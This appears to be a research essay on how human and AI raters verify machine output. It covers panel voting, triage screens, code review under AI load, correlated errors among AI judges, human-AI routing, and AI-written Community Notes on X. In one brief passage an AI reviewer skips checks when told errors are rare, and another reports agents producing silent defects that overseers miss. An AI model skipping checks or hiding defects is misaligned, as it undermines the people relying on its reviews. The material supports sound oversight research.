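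Stopping early does not correct mistakes that raters share. In the earlier example with 800 ordinary claims and 200 misleading ones, stopping at a lead of two gives an accuracy of 0.784 with about three ratings per claim, compared with 0.786 with five ratings on every claim. On the misleading claims, the first two raters often agree on the wrong answer, and the panel stops there. Continued disagreement suggests that an item is hard or has more than one reasonable rating. At p = 0.7, about 7% of items would still be undecided after six votes, and an organiser could send those to a specialist.

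There is a cost in time, because later raters must wait for earlier votes, which the organiser must still keep hidden from them.

### What triage can and cannot do

*Triage* means choosing which items the panel should rate. A program might look for claims that contain a statistic but no source, and send only those to the panel.

How much this can help is the subject of a mathematical model by Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*. A cheap screen gives a score to K items, and people then verify at most B of them. A share h of the items is worth verifying, for example because they contain an error. The quality of the screen, J, is the amount of information its score carries about whether an item belongs to that share, measured in bits. Whatever rule selects the items, the proportion of verified items that were worth verifying is at most about

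h + 0.59 × √(J × K / B)

Random checking achieves h, and the rest is the most that screening can add. Multiplying by B gives the number of useful checks. The part due to screening grows with √(JKB), a relationship Lei You calls the "JaKoB" law.

Suppose people can verify 1,000 of 100,000 claims, and 5% of the claims contain an error. Checking claims at random would find 50 errors on average. Now suppose a screen chooses which claims to check. A perfect screen would provide 0.29 bits of information per claim about whether it contains an error, but this one provides only 0.001, about a third of one percent of that. With this screen, the share of checked claims that contain an error can be at most 0.05 + 0.59 × √0.1, or 23.6%, so people would find at most 236 errors.

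That figure is an upper limit, and most weak screens will fall far below it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model's formula for weak screens predicts about 72 errors. Screening 200,000 claims instead of 100,000 would add only about two more, because the top 1,000 scores would barely improve. The gain is much larger if a few items score far above the rest, as a claim might if it cites a court case that does not exist. Lei You suggests that further screening is probably not worthwhile if doubling the screened pool does not noticeably improve the best few candidates.

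Even a perfect screen would find only 1,000 of the 5,000 errors in this example, because people can verify only 1,000 items. The model also assumes that verification shows for certain whether an item was worth checking, which a panel cannot do. It further assumes that nobody is trying to fool the screen, but a false claim with a plausible-looking source would pass the program described above.

If people rate only flagged items, they also never learn how many errors the screen misses. To estimate this, they could reserve a tenth of their verdicts for items picked at random. At 100 a day, these would total 3,000 in a month, enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about 0.8 percentage points if the verdicts were correct.

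A system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much checking it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. The second system may have needed less review because its errors were easier to locate in advance.

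### Does the verifiable share of work fall as machines produce more?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the limit on a highly automated economy will be people's capacity to verify what machines do. Their model compares two costs for every task. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

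Finding out whether an output is good can take anywhere from milliseconds, for a compiler error, to years, for an investment in a start-up. Experts can often shorten the wait by foreseeing the outcome, but they charge more. An expert who needs half the time at three times the hourly wage makes verification 50% more expensive.

Machines take over a task when automating it costs less than paying a person, and people can verify it when checking costs less than the budget for verification. Computing power grows faster than expertise, so Catalini and colleagues expect a widening gap between the tasks machines can do and the tasks people can afford to check.

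For example, suppose machines can do 30 of 100 tasks, and people can verify 24 of those. Later, machines can do 80, and people can verify 36 of those. The share of machine work that people can verify has fallen from 80% to 45%, but the number of machine tasks they can verify has risen by half. The number they can't verify has risen from 6 to 44. In this model, cheaper automation alone can never reduce the number of tasks that machines do and people can verify.

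Three assumptions determine how serious that is. One is that human capacity barely grows. The model holds total human time constant, but people can move from producing to checking, and automation gives them a reason to. In the long run, though, Catalini and colleagues expect expertise to shrink, because junior workers learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that machines are taking over.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) models what happens when capacity grows more slowly than the load, which is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes to review. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. If it grows by 15%, the delay is five years. Overload never happens if capacity starts above the load and grows by at least the same percentage every year. Naito calls the model an uncalibrated hypothesis,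 but sudden surges do occur. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

The argument also leaves out mechanical checks. A computer can run a unit test, which checks whether a piece of code gives the expected result, and can confirm that a cited article exists. Catalini and colleagues count a check as machine work once it becomes measurable in this way, so by their definition human verification covers only what machines cannot yet check. Naito likewise excludes fields where a mechanical check can establish correctness. If such checks settled 60% of 100,000 items, 1,000 verdicts would cover 2.5% of the remaining items instead of 1% of the full set. If they settled 99%, the panel could cover everything left. People would still have to decide whether a test checks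 the right thing. AI raters could also check some of the remaining items, but their mistakes need separate study.

Finally, the model assumes that unverified machine work has no productive value and adds hidden risk. This seems too strict for much everyday output. A correct answer about train times is useful even if nobody checked it, and a wrong one does limited harm. The assumption is more reasonable for drug doses.

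The claim is therefore convincing for output that needs human judgement, does serious damage when it is wrong, and grows faster than the number of people able to judge it. It is less convincing as a prediction about work in general, because nobody knows how much of it mechanical checks will cover.

### Why better models can be harder to check

Coverage counts every rating as equally useful, but people are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied this effect on DiagnosUs, a platform for labeling medical images. Raters looked for blasts, a type of immature blood cell. Blasts always made up 20% of the cases they had to label, but the researchers varied how often blasts appeared among the practice cases for which raters received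 the correct answer.

Raters missed fewer blasts when the practice cases contained a balanced mix of positives and negatives. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses, and a statistical correction before combining the judgements improved accuracy further. An organiser can therefore reduce misses without changing the real items, although practice cases take some of the raters' time.

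The prevalence effect is a particular problem for panels because it pushes all raters in the same direction. Suppose each rater catches 70% of false claims when errors are common but only 45% when they are rare. A majority of five independent raters would then catch 41% of false claims when errors are rare, down from 84%. Adding raters would lower the panel's catch rate further, since each rater now misses more errors than they catch.

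Rare errors also make rejections less reliable, even when raters stay just as alert. If 20 of 1,000 claims are false, five raters with p = 0.7 catch 17 of them and wrongly reject about 160 true claims. Fewer than one rejection in ten is right, compared with more than half when 200 claims are false. So when a model makes fewer mistakes, its outputs need more accurate raters, or more raters per item, before anyone can act on a rejection.

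Raters may miss fewer errors in total even if they detect a smaller share of them. If a model's error rate drops from 20% to 2% and raters' detection rate drops from 70% to 50%, the errors they miss per 1,000 claims fall from 60 to 10. But if cheaper output leads people to use ten times as many claims, raters miss 100 errors, more than before.

Some of the decline in checking may be a sensible response to the time it takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked financial briefs. The reviewer was told that checking a line took three minutes and that a missed error would waste ten hours. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When the reviewer was told that 2% did, it checked nothing in three out of four cases. The experiment is not evidence about people, but a person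 paid per item would have a similar incentive to skip checks.

Errors that cause no obvious failure are hard to catch, even for people who are trying. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced these silent defects. Participants often missed them while feeling highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

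Better displays of an AI system's work may not make raters more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Faster checking lets a fixed pool of raters verify more outputs, but the added confidence is a drawback if a panel gives confident votes more weight.

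### What happened when a software company doubled its output

Code review is one of the few areas where researchers have observed output growing faster than people's capacity to check it. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, and a colleague usually reads each one before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

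By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total rose by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers rose by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
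| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |

Total human effort increased, although these percentages don't show it. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. On that scale, the number that received a written comment from a reviewer rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and most of the extra work consisted of approvals without comment.

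Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the data do not show exactly how much attention declined. But the median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61, so reviewers were probably not reading everything as closely as before.

The company cleared the backlog without reviewing faster. Among pull requests that received written comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Across all completed pull requests, the cutoff for the slowest tenth peaked at about 66 hours and then fell in early 2026, mainly because more pull requests bypassed this kind of review.

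He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is weak evidence that less human review was harmless. Such measures miss security holes, code that is hard to maintain, and faults nobody has noticed yet. The automated reviewers may also have caught some of the problems people no longer looked for.

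The company is a single case, and conditions there favoured producing code because it set no limit on spending for AI tools. Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. People usually reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests that showed traces of AI use than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell whether or not AI had helped to write the pull requests.

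Companies disagree about whether to resist this trend. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that people must not review code, while other developers insist that a person should approve every change. The paper recommends that companies plan review capacity as carefully as production by setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking the code that nobody has read.

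## Can AI raters enlarge the panel?

AI raters can do much of a panel's work, but adding more of them brings little independent judgement because different models tend to be wrong about the same items. People's mistakes seem to overlap less with the models' mistakes, so adding one person can improve a panel more than adding several more models, particularly on items where the models are unsure.

### Nine models worth two independent raters

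In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, two Llama 4 models from Meta, and one model each from Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

The main task was to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets in ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people labelled every item, and used the most common label for each item as the reference answer. People disagreed strongly on a third of the items, so the set was harder than usual.

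On the first dataset, MNLI, single models were right 67.5% of the time on average, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. This correlation is 0 when two raters' errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If every pair in a panel of n raters has the same error correlation ρ, the average of their judgements is only as precise as the average from n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent raters, which is the panel's *effective number* of raters. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.18, independent raters. Five of them were equivalent to 1.96, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 2.6.

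The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items. Kohli simulated nine models with the same error rates but independent errors, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. The jury theorem gives 90% for nine raters with p = 0.7, but it assumes two possible answers. With three possible answers, independent raters who are wrong often split their votes between the two wrong ones.

| Dataset | AI panel | Best single model | Predicted if independent | Effective number |
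|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

SNLI uses the same task as MNLI. In AlphaNLI, the rater chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench, the rater chooses the better of two answers to a prompt.

The best single model matched or beat the panel on most of these tasks, but nobody can identify it without reference answers. The best model was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A developer without reference answers would do better with the panel (72.0%) than with a randomly chosen model (67.5%).

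Agreement among the nine models was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. All nine gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Kohli estimates that the error rate would be about 0.02% if the raters were independent.

Some of these errors are debatable. All nine models missed the reference answer on 51 items, but on 22 of those, fewer than half of the 100 people chose it. Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the problem, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent raters. The models also shared a tendency to report contradictions where people found none, which accounted for about half of the 51 items.

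Choosing models from different developers barely helped. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between two models from the same developer and at 0.39 between models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking every model to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

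Better aggregation rules did not solve the problem either. The Dawid-Skene algorithm, which estimates each rater's reliability from the votes alone, scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the plain majority. Weighting models by their measured accuracy reached 72.2%. Kohli also tried weights that account for the correlations, which raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1%, about a fifth of the way to the accuracy predicted for independent raters, but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. When most of the panel makes the same mistake, only a rule that sides with the minority can correct it, and it is rarely possible to tell from the votes alone when to do that.

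### Are people more independent than models?

Kohli estimates that panels of people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, roughly twice the figure for the AI panel, and suggests that the shortfall is specific to AI raters. The comparison can't support that conclusion because of how Kohli simulates people.

For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pooled labels of the 100 people. If 70 of them had chosen the reference answer, each drawn label had a 70% chance of being right, whatever the other nine were. A simulated rater's labels therefore come from different people on different items. This removes any correlation between particular people who habitually misread sentences in the same way or who influence each other. The only remaining correlation arises because some items divide people more than others.

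The scoring also favours people, because the reference answer is the most common label from the same 100 people, so the crowd's majority is always scored as correct. If most people misread a sentence, their misreading becomes the reference answer, and nine models that read it correctly appear to have made nine correlated errors.

Real panels of people also fall well short of independence. In the study by Jain and colleagues, voting raised people's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while voting among nine models on MNLI raised accuracy by 4.5 points. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but both gains are far smaller than independent raters would achieve. Kohli recommends caution whenever the effective number is less than half the size of the panel. Two of the three simulated human panels also fall below that threshold, with effective numbers of 4.8 and 4.0 out of ten.

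### Do newer models share fewer mistakes?

The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. But a panel of stronger models still gains from voting only if their mistakes fall on different items. Wrong votes do the most damage when they agree, because scattered wrong votes rarely win. According to Kohli, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

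*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a more recent test, and its models include Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Twelve models judged 1,119 references without search tools. Just over half of the references were faulty, because either the cited work did not exist or its details were wrong. The researchers made most of these by altering real records. The correct references came mainly from DBLP, a database of computer science publications.

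| | Faulty references caught | Correct references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the twelve models | 77% | 33% |
| At least 7 of 12 models flag it | 77.9% | 19.1% |
| At least 11 of 12 models flag it | 49.5% | 4.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 91.6% | 16.1% |

The majority vote reduced false alarms but caught only slightly more faulty references than the average model. Twelve independent models with the same average detection rate would have caught at least 96% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone caught more faulty references than the majority vote and raised fewer false alarms.

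The models share mistakes partly because each learns from text up to a certain date and may treat anything later as suspect. On a separate set of papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of the real ones, up from 41.1% on older papers. Eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7%. A majority vote would probably reject many real papers because they were new. Models with later cut-off dates did much better, so newer models can remove some shared mistakes, at least until papers appear that are later than their own cut-off dates.

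AI raters can also confirm mistakes already in the reference answers. An audit of the benchmark found that its original labels had marked some real papers as faulty references. Kim and colleagues then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge 52 of these papers and 80 invented citations without seeing the labels. The models' majority verdict was correct for 97.5% of the invented citations but only 32.7% of the real papers. If the benchmark's creators had used these three models to check their labels, the majority verdict would have matched most of the wrong ones.

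The 32.7% overstates how badly such a panel would do on ordinary papers. These 52 papers were in the test because an earlier process had got them wrong, and the scoring counted "uncertain" as "invented". Still, the vote did not help on this test. DeepSeek-V3.2 alone was right on 87.1% of all 132 items, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote.

On some tasks, adding AI raters improves the verdict. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used data that other researchers released in 2025, in which eight AI raters had judged another model's answers. The paper compared a single verdict from a randomly chosen rater with the majority of nine such verdicts.

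On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the majority accepted 95.5% of correct answers, up from 93.1% for a single verdict. It also accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, up from 50.7%. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight AI raters, and voting made these answers more likely to be accepted. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single AI rater did, and 7% more correct ones.

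As with people, extra votes help on items that most raters judge correctly and hurt on items that most get wrong.

### Where people and models correct each other

People are useful additions to an AI panel when they fail for different reasons than the models do. Tan and colleagues gave their real photographs and synthetic images to people and to four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL). The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.84. People's results correlated with each model's at only 0.26 to 0.34.

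One synthetic image showed burnt toast on a plate beside freshly diced tomatoes. All four models classified it as real, and GPT-5.1 cited the natural textures and lighting. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt toast with fresh tomatoes. People's written reasons often drew on this kind of everyday experience, but the models' reasons almost never did.

Because of this difference in correlation, adding one person to a model can provide more independent judgement than adding three more models. Four equally accurate models whose errors correlate at 0.75 are equivalent to 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.75), or 1.23, independent raters. One model and one person whose errors correlate at 0.3 are equivalent to 2 / 1.3, or 1.54.

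The true difference may be smaller. Most of the synthetic images had only one or two human judgements, and one person's random errors lower their correlation with any other rater. The four models also got every real photograph right, which makes their results look more alike.

Even so, people and models made some different mistakes. On 18.8% of images, the majority of people was right and the majority of models was wrong. The reverse was true on 10.4%, and both were wrong on 15.2%. Combining them would reach 84.8% accuracy if the organiser always knew which majority to believe, but in practice the organiser needs a rule for choosing.

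None of the four models called any of the 200 real photographs synthetic, so a flag from even one model is strong evidence that an image is synthetic. Requiring flags from at least three models would have caught only 35.7% of the synthetic images, whereas accepting a flag from any one would have caught 61.2%. Human raters could then concentrate on the images that no model flagged.

A majority vote is a poor rule for raters who err in only one direction. But the alternative, acting on any single flag, depends on the models almost never raising a false alarm. 200 photographs are not enough to establish that, because the true rate for a given model could still be as high as 1.5%. On the references in HALLMARK, where models often raised false alarms, rejecting every reference that any model flagged would have rejected 88.1% of the correct ones.

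### Sending people the items a model is unsure about

People and AI raters can divide the items between them instead of voting together on every one. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built an AI rater that breaks a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the AI rater's confidence.

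Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI rater was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI rater's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, or about thirty more correct verdicts than the AI rater alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure this gain, so the gain could be slightly smaller on new sentences, although a range of other cut-offs also worked.

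The effect on verification capacity is much larger, because people had to rate only 15% of the sentences. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, a pool that gives 10,000 ratings a day could cover about 12,500 sentences this way, compared with 1,800 if people rated everything.

The main weakness is that people never see the AI rater's confident mistakes. In about 125 of its 236 mistakes, its confidence was above the cut-off. Reducing these mistakes requires a better AI rater or a more cautious cut-off, and estimating how many there are requires people to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

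Routing also requires a measure of confidence that tracks accuracy. When Tan and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 7, GPT-5.1 was right on 65% of the images it rated 5 but only 29% of those it rated 7. Sending its low-confidence images to people would have given them the images it was more often right about. Jain and colleagues got better results by measuring confidence as agreement between repeated runs, though on a different task.

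Disagreement between different models can serve the same purpose. In Kohli's test, the majority was right on 90.9% of MNLI items when all nine models agreed and on 63.1% when any of them disagreed. A panel of similar models can therefore help choose which items people should check, even if it judges the hard ones poorly.

A conventional program can also do the first round of checking. Kim and colleagues wrote one that compares references with bibliographic databases and passes only the unresolved ones to a model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the system caught 99.0% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of correct ones. They developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat the result as an upper limit.

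In another test, GPT-5.1 received the program's findings as evidence and gave the final verdict. The program alone caught 98.5% of the references with swapped authors, but GPT-5.1 caught only 47.8% because it often dismissed mismatches as database errors.

### Which kinds of AI assistance help human raters?

AI systems can also help people rate the items that remain. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with unassisted rating, using a separate group of raters for each. The raters judged sentences on which the AI rater had low confidence. The table compares seven of these forms with unassisted rating, separately for sentences the AI rater got right and sentences it got wrong.

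| What raters saw | When the AI rater was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
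| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of assistance that significantly improved accuracy overall. When the AI rater was right, people who saw its evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without assistance. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

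Adding the AI rater's reasoning and verdict helped people more when it was right, bringing their accuracy to 86%. But it also led to *over-reliance*, meaning that when the AI rater was wrong, people did worse than they would have alone. Warnings in the interface that its output might be misleading did not prevent this.

Over-reliance harms a panel more than the accuracy of single raters shows, because several members may copy the same wrong verdict. Quoted evidence let raters judge more for themselves. In a follow-up experiment with evidence, accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences was 75.1% for single ratings and 84.5% for the majority vote. Using these majority verdicts raised the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

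Practice may explain part of that two-point gain. The unassisted ratings came from the first round, while some of the people who rated with evidence had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, single unassisted ratings across the full set were 82.7% accurate, up from 75.1% at the start. The combined system reached 90.3% without assistance. Evidence no longer made a measurable difference to these more practised raters. Showing them the AI rater's full output, including its verdict and confidence, significantly lowered their accuracy.

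An organiser could therefore offer quoted evidence to new raters and test from time to time whether it still helps. The organiser would do best to hide AI raters' verdicts until people have answered, for the same reason as hiding other people's votes.

### How much human labelling can an AI rater save?

Developers also use AI raters to estimate how often a model is right. An AI rater scores every answer, people label a sample, and the developer uses the differences between the AI scores and human labels in that sample to correct the overall score. This correction removes the AI rater's average bias, but it still needs human labels.

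Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved a limit on the saving in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. According to Kohli's summary, if the AI rater is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half.

The number of human labels saved depends on how closely the AI rater's scores follow the correct ones. If their correlation is r and AI scores are practically free, a standard correction reduces the number of human labels needed to a fraction 1 − r² of the original. Halving the number requires a correlation of about 0.71.

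A simple case shows why that is hard to reach. Suppose the AI rater answers each question itself and marks the model's answer as correct if the two match. Both are right with probability p, make independent mistakes, and never give the same wrong answer. Then

r² = p / (1 + p)

which is always below one half. At p = 0.8, r² is 0.44, so the developer needs about 556 labels instead of 1,000. If the two sometimes give the same wrong answer, the AI rater marks it as correct, and the saving shrinks. An AI rater that gave exactly the same answers as the model would approve everything and save nothing.

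The limit does not apply if the AI rater is clearly more capable than the model it evaluates, but a developer testing its strongest model may have no such rater. The limit also does not restrict how many individual verdicts people can leave to AI raters, as in the routing experiment. It assumes that the labels used for the correction are true. If the labels come from a human panel whose members share a mistake, the correction carries that mistake into the model's score, and collecting more labels from the same panel will not remove it.

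## What happened when AI systems began writing Community Notes?

By June 2026, one AI system was writing more than half of the Community Notes that X showed to the public, though its notes received less than a quarter of the volunteers' ratings. Raters tend to like AI-written notes slightly better than notes by people. It is still unclear whether the AI-written notes are more accurate, because X asks raters whether a note is helpful, and people can find an inaccurate note helpful.

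Community Notes are short, sourced comments that appear beneath posts on X and correct them or add context. X, then called Twitter, started the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's notes as "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". A note's panel consists of the volunteers who choose to rate it. An algorithm combines their ratings and shows the note to everyone, rejects it, or leaves it undecided until more ratings come in.

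### How bridging chooses a note

A majority vote would let whichever political side had more raters decide. X instead uses *bridging*, an aggregation rule that favours items approved by raters who usually disagree with each other. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the algorithm, which predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n as

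rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to approve notes, and i_u is how much more generous rater u is than other raters. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n, so their product is high when the two match. The remaining term, i_n, is the approval that neither generosity nor a shared viewpoint explains, and X uses it as the note's score.

The algorithm estimates all these terms from past ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It has no information about anyone's politics, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the viewpoint term closely matches political leaning, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right.

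Suppose 20 people rate two notes. Sixteen are on the left (f_u = −1) and four on the right (f_u = +1). They are all equally generous (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.5.

| | Approvals on the left | Approvals on the right | Total | f_n | Score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 16 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 12 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 15 | 0 | 0.25 |

For note A, the formula must give 1 for raters on the left and 0 for those on the right. Solving 0.5 + i_n − f_n = 1 and 0.5 + i_n + f_n = 0 gives f_n = −0.5 and i_n = 0, so viewpoint explains all of the note's support. Note B has one fewer approval but scores higher because three-quarters of each side approve of it. In this simple case, the score is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.5, so the four raters on the right together count as much as the sixteen on the left.

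The real algorithm also pulls every score towards zero with a fixed penalty, which matters most for notes with few ratings. Suppose equal numbers of raters come from each side, three-quarters of each side approve, and the penalty has the weight of five ratings. With n ratings, the score is 0.25 × n / (n + 5), which is 0.15 for eight ratings and 0.24 for eighty. A note that everyone likes can therefore miss the threshold because few people have rated it. This helps explain why, in practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X shows it.

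Bridging reduces the effect of political bias, but a note that repeats a myth both left and right believe will still get a high score. An accurate note that one side dislikes will look like note A.

The algorithm also learns only one main division, whichever best explains the ratings. Meta built its own notes programme on X's algorithm, and the Oversight Board's *Community Notes*, an advisory opinion for Meta, gives an expert's example of a country where contributors rate notes according to whether a post supports a particular soccer star. Bridging would then mean agreement between the player's fans and critics, even if the country's serious conflicts lay elsewhere. The Board also warns that two opposed majority groups may share a prejudice against a minority, which would help a harmful note pass.

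### Late notes and notes that never appear

The requirement for broad agreement made Community Notes slow and selective long before AI systems began writing notes. One study cited by the Oversight Board found that, between January 2021 and January 2025, X showed 8.3% of proposed notes, after an average delay of 26 hours, and left 87.7% undecided. Another found that notes came an average of 65.7 hours after the original post.

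These averages make the usual wait look longer than it is, because a few notes take days. Purnell (2026) analysed X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026 in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute. Among human notes that reached a verdict, half did so within 6.3 hours of being written, while the mean was 20.4 hours. Both figures exclude the time before a note is written and the notes that never reach a verdict.

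Those missing notes are probably the larger problem. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts on X for which someone had proposed an accurate note. Users never saw the note in 74% of cases. During the 2024 Southport riots in Britain, five prominent accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts, and only one received a note.

Meta's programme started similarly. In September 2025, the company had published 6% of more than 15,000 proposed notes, or about 900, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*. The number of published notes passed 2,000 by the end of that month, so the low rate partly reflected how new the programme was.

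### AI may write, but only people rate

In 2025, Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed that AI systems should write notes alongside people, but that only people should rate them. They argued that trust in a note comes from the varied people who approve it, regardless of who wrote it. AI systems could respond within minutes and cover obscure claims that no volunteer would get to.

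They also warned that AI systems could produce more notes than people could rate, leaving too few raters for the most important notes. One remedy they suggested was to reuse a note that people had already approved when the same claim appeared in another post. They also warned about notes that are polished and persuasive but wrong.

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Purnell counted 93 notes by AI writers that month and 8,109 in February 2026. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that, by mid-November 2025, the most prolific Community Notes contributor was an AI account that had published 1,143 notes in eleven weeks. In an early reading from a tracker run by the online publication Indicator, AI writers had written about 23% of the notes shown.

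Much of this growth came from the platform itself. Renée DiResta, who built an AI writer to check claims about the 2026 US midterm elections, reports that X runs the six AI accounts that dominate the programme. Purnell, by contrast, had treated the operators of AI writers as unknown and described the most productive as small-scale, often individuals. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes the Community Writer, which Miller, Baxter and colleagues built and run. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok language models.

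X's staff therefore design the scoring algorithm and also run the writer that does best under it. There are some safeguards. The Community Writer uses the same public interface as outside AI writers, and X has published the writer's code and a list of its accounts.

### How the Community Writer decides what to submit

An AI writer must first submit 50 trial notes. At least 95% must contain links that load, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. A small model trained on past ratings also scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claims without giving opinions. None of these checks tests whether a linked page supports the note. Of the 65 accounts that started, 32 went on to publish notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active when Miller and colleagues counted them.

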